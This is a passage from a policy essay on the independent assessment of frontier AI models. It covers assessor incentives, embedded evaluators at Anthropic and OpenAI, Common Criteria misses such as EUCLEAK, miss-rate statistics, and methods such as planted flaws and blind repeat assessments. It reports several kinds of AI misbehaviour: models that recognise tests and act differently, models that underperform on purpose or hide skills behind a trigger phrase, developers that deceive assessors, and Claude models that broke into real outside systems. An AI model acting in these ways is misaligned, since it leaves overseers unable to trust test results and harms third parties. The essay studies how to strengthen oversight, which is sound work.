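Suppose similar rules in the earlier example cut q from 0.5 to 0.05 and raised p from 0.05 to 0.25. The expected cost of honesty would fall to $100,000, and L would need to exceed only $400,000 instead of $20 million. Even a small nonprofit could have that much to lose. These figures are made up, and we can't get better ones for each change from the experiment, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together.

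### A market with few assessors and few clients

Assigning auditors by lottery made sense in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to draw from. It would probably be less useful for the most capable AI models, because only a handful of companies build them and few organizations can assess them.

Random assignment still helps in a small market. If the body draws lots among three qualified assessors, each has a one-in-three chance of the next job, whatever it wrote in its last report. But conflicts of interest can disqualify some of them. If one sells consulting to the developer and another hopes to be bought by it, only one is left, and the developer knows in advance who it will be. Assessors also differ in skill far more than people who measure chimney smoke, so the body has to draw only from those who can do the particular job.

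Central payment carries over most easily. Developers could pay a fee to the authorization body, which would then hire the assessor. But a developer can still give an assessor early access to models for research, or hire its staff, so central payment does not bring V to zero.

Back-checks are harder for AI models than they were in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same instrument. Checking an AI model again requires another skilled team and a lot of computing, and two honest teams may still reach different results, for example because one has better tools. In a small field, the second team is also likely to be the first team's competitors or friends. The body could reduce the cost by having its own staff rerun a random part of each assessment from the logs.

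The threat of dismissal behind L is also weaker. A regulator with many auditors can dismiss a dishonest one and lose little capacity, but a body that dismissed one of three AI assessors would lose a third of its capacity, and the assessors would know it. Smaller penalties, such as returning the fee or a few months without assignments, would be more believable.

I would therefore expect the *direction* of the Gujarat result to carry over, but not its size.

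### When the experts work for the applicant

New payment rules are little help if the only people who understand the product work for the company that makes it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this by letting aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

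Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traced part of the failure to the FAA's practice of delegating its work to Boeing employees. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

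Those employees had little to gain from speaking up. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the respondents who held this role had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. For these employees, V is their career. Boeing also had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, and closer attention to MCAS could have led to that requirement.

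The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at an early stage to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An authorization body with a long queue and a small staff would face the same pressure to delegate.

The official inquiries did not all blame delegation itself. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, took a middle position. It concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. This seems right to me, because the FAA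 could not ask for the ten-second test when it did not know enough to suspect that such a test existed.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress still let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer. The law penalizes supervisors who interfere with these employees, protects their direct contact with FAA staff, and limits what the agency may delegate before it has reviewed the critical parts of a design. It also ended bonuses that rewarded FAA officials for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

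These reforms lower q, but only to a limited extent. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

AI developers have the same advantage in expertise. An authorization body could sensibly let their engineers run some of the tests, but it should choose the tests itself, receive the raw results, and have enough staff who can tell when something is missing. It should also hear from the engineers without their managers present.

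### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun letting outside assessors work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic began with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise as well as the financial independence that the company already demanded of its outside reviewers. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto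 publication.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors the company signed up in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce are research organizations that study how AI models misbehave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December and says the access is not "employee-like." Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

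| Assessor | What the developer provides | What the assessor sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Free tokens, equipment and workspace; no payment | Internal tools and data; interviews with staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| METR at OpenAI | Access to versions and records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
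| Apollo at OpenAI | Tools and computing | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems; some staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Computing, devices and workspace; no payment | A handful of models, including at least one in internal use only; selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

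Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An offer of that size would be far larger than any fee. If a harsh report made a $5 billion sale one percentage point less likely, the report would cost Goodfire $50 million on average, and at p = 0.05, L would have to exceed $1 billion. Goodfire may do excellent research for OpenAI, but an authorization body should not let it assess the company.

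METR and Transluce refuse cash from developers but still depend on them for access, which this kind of work requires and which they cannot buy elsewhere. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes and free tokens are worth a great deal of money. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

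These descriptions of q and V are fair, but they show only that METR has a reason to be lenient. Its published work is some evidence that it has not been. In May, METR (2026) called the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate, even though it agreed with the conclusion, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later. So far, q looks low, but it might rise if a bad report could delay a product for months, which none of METR's reports has yet been able to do.

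Redaction is a problem even when the assessor is honest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers, which is reasonable because the report was about how the company builds models so fast. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from any exceptions marked in the text, those companies had made no further redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

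METR's right to disclose the redactions is useful because it lets readers know that evidence is missing, but they still cannot check how METR interpreted that evidence. Redaction therefore lowers p in the condition, because fewer people can notice a false pass. An authorization body could avoid most of this problem by receiving every report in full and letting the developer redact only the public version. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is only a partial model, because the committee oversees OpenAI from within OpenAI's own structure and an authorization body would be outside it.

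OpenAI's rules on conversations are even tighter. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach the assessors, but the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Boeing, a few employees knew the most important fact, but the regulator did not. An OpenAI engineer who knew a similar fact could not tell Apollo much about it until OpenAI had been told of the contact.

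Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. A pilot can reasonably start small, but an authorization body should write its own terms, because under OpenAI's terms the company decides whether assessors get what they ask for. Transluce has promised to publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, and the body could easily adopt the same rule immediately.

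Delaying publication is easier to justify. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an assessor has found a universal jailbreak, publishing the method at once would help attackers. Delay is dangerous when the model is already on sale, because customers keep using it without seeing the report. Under a release gate, the authorization body would have the report before the model went on sale, so a delay in publishing it would do much less harm.

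None of these arrangements tests how authorizing cyber-capable models would work. OpenAI's four assessments concentrate on whether models misbehave during training and internal use. Testing offensive cybersecurity abilities requires other skills, and OpenAI has used separate outside groups for it, including for GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers don't consider the findings in their decisions.

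### Too few assessors

METR has about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, and not all of them evaluate models. Its study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR now has commitments at both companies whose releases prompted this debate. Working for several developers makes an assessor less dependent on any one of them, but leaves fewer outsiders who could check its work.

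People also move between developers and assessors. Miles Brundage, lead author of a proposal for auditing AI companies, used to work at OpenAI, as did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left for Anthropic in 2025. This matters even if nobody has behaved badly. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, but their friendships there could make them reluctant to report those problems.

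The prospect of a future job may be a bigger problem than a past one. Suppose an assessor earning $250,000 a year could earn $1 million a year at a developer and would stay four years. She would gain $3 million by moving. If a harsh report cut her chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points, honesty would cost her $600,000 on average, and at p = 0.05 she would need to have $12 million at stake to offset that. Paying her employer centrally would not change this.

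The standard safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which an assessor may not join a company she has assessed. After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from auditing a company that had hired a member of their audit team into a senior financial post within the past year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also calls for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business from an audit requirement, but these rules would mostly constrain their employers.

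Cooling-off rules have bigger drawbacks in a small field. Some of the best researchers may refuse to become assessors if they can't work for a leading developer for a year afterward, which is a long time in AI. Barring recent developer employees from becoming assessors would exclude many of the people who know most about how these companies work. I would make the ban on assessors moving to developers strict and pay them well for accepting it. For people coming from a developer, it may be enough to bar them from assessing that developer's models for a year or two, since they could assess a competitor's in the meantime.

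The supply of assessors can grow. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting assessors in tiers, with endorsements for specialties, and suggest that organizations form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The authorization body could do this job itself for the assessors it hires.

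Bigger firms would bring staff and money, but also other conflicts of interest. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting company large enough not to depend on any one AI developer. But in December 2025 Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it had other services to sell besides auditing. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

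The most natural assessors for cyber-capable models are security companies whose staff already break into systems professionally. Many of these companies want access to the models they would be assessing, and a Glasswing partner such as CrowdStrike would fall behind its competitors if it lost that access. The authorization body would need to guarantee these companies access to restricted models for a fixed period before hiring them, so that a developer could not withdraw it after a bad report.

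## Checking that assessments detect real danger

Even an assessor with no reason to be lenient can miss a dangerous model. An authorization body needs to know how often this happens, because approval is weak evidence of safety if most dangerous models would also pass.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 90% of the models developers submit are adequately safe, and that 98% of those pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model is adequate once it has passed:

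P(adequate | pass) = (0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × m)

The miss rate, m, is the share of inadequate models that pass the assessment. Before the assessment, everyone was 90% confident that the model was adequate. If m is 90%, a pass raises that confidence only to about 91%, and about one approved model in 11 is inadequate. If m is 30%, a pass raises it to about 97%, and about one approved model in 30 is inadequate.

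The two schemes would be hard to tell apart from outside. The first passes 97% of applicants and the second passes 91%, and a high pass rate could just mean that the applicants are good. The difference is clearer among the models that fail. Under the first scheme, only 36% of them are actually inadequate, so most of the developers it turns away have a legitimate complaint. Under the second, 80% of the models that fail are inadequate.

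Estimating m requires identifying inadequate products that passed. This is difficult even in security certification, which has a much longer record than AI assessment.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

A secure element is a small chip that stores secret keys and is supposed to protect them even from someone holding the device. Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, makes the secure elements in YubiKeys, small devices that people plug in to prove their identity when they log in. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) showed how to extract the keys. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the chips and the faulty code at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

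A YubiKey proves its identity by signing a message from the website. Each signature uses a permanent private key, d, and a fresh random number, k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message, N is a public constant, and "mod N" means the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. An attacker who learns k for a single signature knows everything in the formula except d, and can solve for d.

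The chip therefore has to keep k hidden while it computes k⁻¹. Infineon's code did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration varied slightly with the numbers. Roche held a probe just above the chip, recorded these differences in the chip's electromagnetic signal, and used them to work out the numbers. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was short enough to find by trial and error.

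The recording takes a few minutes with about €10,000 of equipment, and the calculation took Roche about a day. A thief would also have to open the YubiKey's case and return the device before its owner noticed. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect against fake login pages, a much more common danger.

Roche does not directly explain why the evaluators missed the flaw, but they evidently had enough access. Evaluators can read the source code, whereas he had to infer the algorithm from the signals of a cheap smart card with a similar chip. They more likely missed the flaw because they shared the general belief that the algorithm was safe. Roche quotes a statement in a 2020 research paper that nobody had published an attack of this kind on it. An evaluator who tried every known attack would have found nothing. Roche worked on the problem on and off from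 early 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023, and succeeded only when he returned to it in 2024. A laboratory with a deadline would probably have given up sooner.

All 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had had an independent 5% chance of catching it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95^80, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluators shared a blind spot. Many evaluations also examined the same chip models, since Roche's figures come to 77 certification reports on only 19 models. An authorization body would have the same problem if it hired three AI assessors who had all learned the same jailbreaks from the same papers.

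Infineon wrote a patch, but most chips already in use cannot receive it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which had certified many of the chips, issued three new certificates for patched versions, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The office was still examining other products that use Infineon's code.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

A single miss does not show how common misses are. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in certified products across the whole Common Criteria system. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and wrote software that compared each product's name, maker and version with the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

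The software linked 362 certified products to at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. These figures are minimums, because the software could match just 13% of certificates to any product in the database, which does not include every flaw. Smart card makers rarely report flaws there, so Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of their main analysis. The study therefore provides little evidence about chips like Infineon's.

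The researchers then tested whether products that had undergone stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that stricter requirements always went with fewer or less severe flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
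| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher EAL had about as many known flaws as the others, but the flaws tended to be less severe. The correlation with severity was −0.28, so EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity. Janovsky and colleagues call this relationship strong, which seems generous.

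The evaluations may not have caused even this difference. Vendors may choose high levels mainly for simple products built around security, which might have had milder flaws even without evaluation. The number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them, so a popular product can seem worse than an obscure one. A better study would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones.

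Some cases are more worrying than the averages. One product was certified with three flaws that were already public, and its vendor fixed them three years later. The evaluation of a network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network connection.

### Nobody counted the misses

The body that runs a scheme is much better placed to measure its performance than outsiders using a public database. But GAO found in 2006 that the American scheme, NIAP, had no measures of its effectiveness. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found and the fixes vendors made. NIAP had not collected these records because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors.

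GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting and reporting summary figures, which need not reveal any vendor's secrets. The Defense Department agreed, but in 2007 it explained that NIAP had a tight budget and had focused on redesigning its oversight of evaluations and on charging vendors fees. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

There is better evidence that evaluations lead vendors to fix flaws. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. All four vendors that GAO asked about flaws said evaluators had found some in their products or documentation. Officials at one laboratory said all 90 products they had evaluated had documentation flaws. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited also said evaluation had improved how they developed products, and one of them expected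 its other products to benefit.

Everyone who supplied this evidence had a stake in the scheme. A mistake in a manual is also less serious than a security flaw in a firewall. The number of fixes also doesn't show what share of flaws the assessments missed, since three fixes would be an excellent result for a product with three flaws but a poor one for a product with thirty.

However, the Bayes calculation above leaves out the fixes that developers make because they expect an assessment. Suppose they repair half of the inadequate models before submitting them. The share of adequate applicants then rises from 90% to 95%. Even with a miss rate of 90%, a model that passes is about 95% likely to be adequate, close to the 97% that the much stricter assessment achieved without any repairs. A weak assessment can therefore improve safety as long as developers expect it to be strict, but that effect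 could disappear once they learn how much it misses.

### Why AI models are harder to test

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. An assessor who sees a model write a working exploit knows it can write one, but learns much less from a failure, because someone else might get the model to succeed with better tools, clearer instructions, more computing power or more attempts.

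The number of attempts alone can determine whether an assessment detects a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated attack on a network called Cooling Tower, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an assessor who runs the test once has a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, and one who runs it three times has a 34% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who makes 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

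The test itself can also limit the score. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, tests whether models can use each flaw to run their own code on the target. ExploitGym estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so a model that scored 60% might have succeeded on nearly every flaw where success was possible. An assessor who didn't know this could conclude that the model still had much room to improve.

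Tests of safeguards have a different weakness: their results go out of date. The developer may change a filter or give the model a new tool, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Even if the safeguards stay the same, attackers keep learning. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but if 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking a model on its first day of general release, they would put in about ten times as much effort. If one of them published a method that worked, the rest could use it immediately.

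Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis.

### What outsiders could establish about Anthropic's models

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, skeptics suspected that the company was exaggerating the model's abilities. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding software flaws separately from writing exploits for known flaws.

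For exploits, the answer was fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because several early benchmarks were too easy to show a difference. Others had unknowingly used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. An authorization body could easily make the same mistake if it didn't check which version its assessor had tested.

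Epoch AI could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 major organizations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners usage credits, which increased spending on the search at the same time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found just one more flaw, of low severity.

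An assessor with access to the models could have answered this question by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each found. Epoch AI had to rely on published numbers, many of which came from the developers. This is a good reason for an authorization body to order its own tests.

Even direct access to a model can leave evaluators unsure how dangerous it is. AISI tested Mythos Preview itself, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up over earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Tests on a simulated network without active defenders can show that a model is dangerous to poorly protected targets, but they can't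 show that a well-defended target, such as a bank, is safe from it.

METR's October 2026 review dealt with a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. The reviewers put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

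Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. A method with a high miss rate would probably produce a finding of low risk even when the risk was high, so that finding is weak evidence that the risk is low.

The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even this limited access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

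METR had much more access for its next review, in November, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that an assessor can agree with a developer's overall conclusion and still doubt a part that affects what the developer should do next. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not prove that more access leads to harsher findings.

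### Proposed levels of assurance for AI

Readers need to know how thorough an assessment was before relying on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Unlike the Common Criteria levels, these depend largely on how much of what the company says the assessor has to accept without checking.

| Level | Length | Access the assessor needs | What it should detect | What it could still miss |
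|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and incident records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favorable results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in systems the assessor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
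| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

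In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

AAL-1 would leave a serious gap for a cyber-capable model. An AAL-1 assessor can switch off the safety filters and see whether the model writes exploits, but may miss abilities that take skill to bring out, which a capable attacker would look for. AAL-2 is a more sensible requirement. The assessor would repeat some of the developer's own tests, look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and confirm that it was the same model the company was selling. An AAL-2 assessor still has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving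 it. An authorization body should not rely on that assumption forever, because its power to block a valuable product would give the company a reason to deceive assessors.

A more basic weakness of the scheme is that the columns on what each level detects and misses are reasoned expectations. Nobody has yet measured how many dangerous models an AAL-2 assessment would catch that an AAL-1 assessment would miss. Common Criteria had levels for more than 20 years before Janovsky and colleagues checked them against such a large set of known flaws and found almost no relationship between EAL and the number of flaws. An authorization body for AI should start measuring with its first assessment.

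### Planting flaws

The body could measure how often assessors miss inadequate models by giving them some that it already knows are inadequate. Laboratories that evaluate Common Criteria products already take proficiency tests to gain accreditation, though GAO noted that accreditation does not guarantee their performance. People tend to work harder when they know they are being tested, so the planted cases should look like ordinary applications.

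For a safeguard test, the body could ask a developer to prepare several copies of a system and secretly weaken some of them. One copy might let through harmful requests in a particular language, and another might stop checking requests after the fiftieth turn of a conversation. For a capability test, the developer could train a model to hide its hacking skill unless the user typed a certain phrase. The assessor would receive all the copies under code names and report on each. The body should include some unaltered copies, because otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by failing every copy.

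A few planted flaws are not enough for a useful estimate of an assessor's miss rate. To be 95% confident that an assessor misses fewer than 30% of flaws, the body would need to see it catch nine out of nine, since an assessor with a 30% miss rate would do that only about 4% of the time (0.7^9). Showing a miss rate below 10% with the same confidence would take 29 out of 29. If an assessor misses three out of ten, its measured miss rate is 30%, but its true rate could be as high as 61%. At that rate, using the figures from the start of this section, a pass would mean about 94% confidence instead of 97%.

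An authorization body could not afford 29 full assessments of fake applicants, but it could put several flaws into one system or insert records of staged misuse into the logs that an assessor reviews. It could also combine results across assessors and years, though this would hide differences between good and bad assessors.

Planted flaws can only resemble flaws that somebody has thought of. Before 2024, nobody would have planted EUCLEAK in a test of chip evaluators, because experts believed the algorithm was safe.

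### Repeating assessments blind

The body could also adapt Gujarat's back-checks by having a second team repeat some assessments on the same model without seeing the first team's results. Neither team should know in advance which assessments the body will repeat.

Two independent teams can reveal roughly how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 12 ways around a model's safeguards and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably finds about half of all there are. That suggests a total of about 20:

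total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 flaws, so about four probably remain. The estimate is too low if both teams are good at finding the same flaws. In the extreme case, they agree completely and both miss the flaw that matters, as happened with Infineon's chips. The body should therefore choose second teams with different training and tools. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AAL-4, where several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the results.

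A second look can find incidents that a developer's first search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

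The wider search is reassuring, but less so than its size suggests. The four known incidents tested the search much as planted flaws would, and it found all of them. With only four cases, however, the miss rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than new ones.

Repeating an assessment is practical only if the first team recorded what it did. Janovsky and colleagues complain that Common Criteria laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. They recommend automating tests and describing them in enough detail for others to repeat them. An authorization body could require complete logs and scripts from every assessor, and keep them secret where publication would help attackers.

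### Publishing the miss rates

Every year, the body should publish how many planted flaws each assessor missed, how many serious problems it missed that a second team found, and how many came to light after an approval. It should give counts, such as "missed three of ten," because "30%" alone doesn't show how small the sample was. It should also publish how often each assessor wrongly failed an unaltered model, because developers deserve to know that.

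Some flaws discovered after an assessment will be new even to the best experts, and an assessor that missed one may have done nothing wrong. The body could have a panel decide whether a competent assessor should have found the flaw with the methods known at the time. The body should count the flaw whatever the panel decides, because the public was still exposed to it.

NIAP's experience suggests that the authorization body needs to own the assessment data under its contracts with assessors, so that no agreement with a developer can prevent it from counting flaws. It also needs to set aside money for these checks, since NIAP gave up measurement when its budget was tight. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and make the results public. Any money from AI companies should go through the authorization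 body, like the assessors' fees.

Finally, the body should pay outsiders who find serious flaws in approved models. Assessors work to a deadline and from a list of known attacks, and a second team may well do the same. Roche had neither restriction, and he could return to a problem he had given up on. A standing reward would attract people like him, and each flaw they found would go into the published record of the assessor that passed the model.

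## Budgeting money and time

Repeat assessments, planted flaws and rewards for outsiders all cost money, and review keeps products off the market until it ends. FedRAMP has a long public record of both the expense and the delay. It recently cut the wait for its final decision from more than a year to about a month.

### Four steps to a FedRAMP authorization

Suppose a company sells payroll software over the internet and wants federal customers. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes what the company must do if an agency sponsors it.

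1. Preparation. The company can hire a 3PAO for a readiness assessment, a first look at whether it is likely to pass. It then has to find a federal agency that wants the software enough to sponsor it. The company, the agency and FedRAMP's program office hold a kickoff meeting to go over any gaps.
2. Assessment. The company finishes its system security plan, which sets out the security requirements and how it meets them. The 3PAO plans its tests with the agency's input, carries them out and reports the results. The company then draws up a plan for dealing with the weaknesses that remain.
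3. Agency decision. The agency reviews the documents, raises problems with the company and the 3PAO, and weighs the risk. If it accepts the risk, it issues an authority to operate, which lets it use the software.
4. Final program review. FedRAMP's staff read the 3PAO's test plan and report, and the company fixes any problems they find. FedRAMP then lists the software as authorized, and other agencies can reuse the evidence when they make their own decisions.

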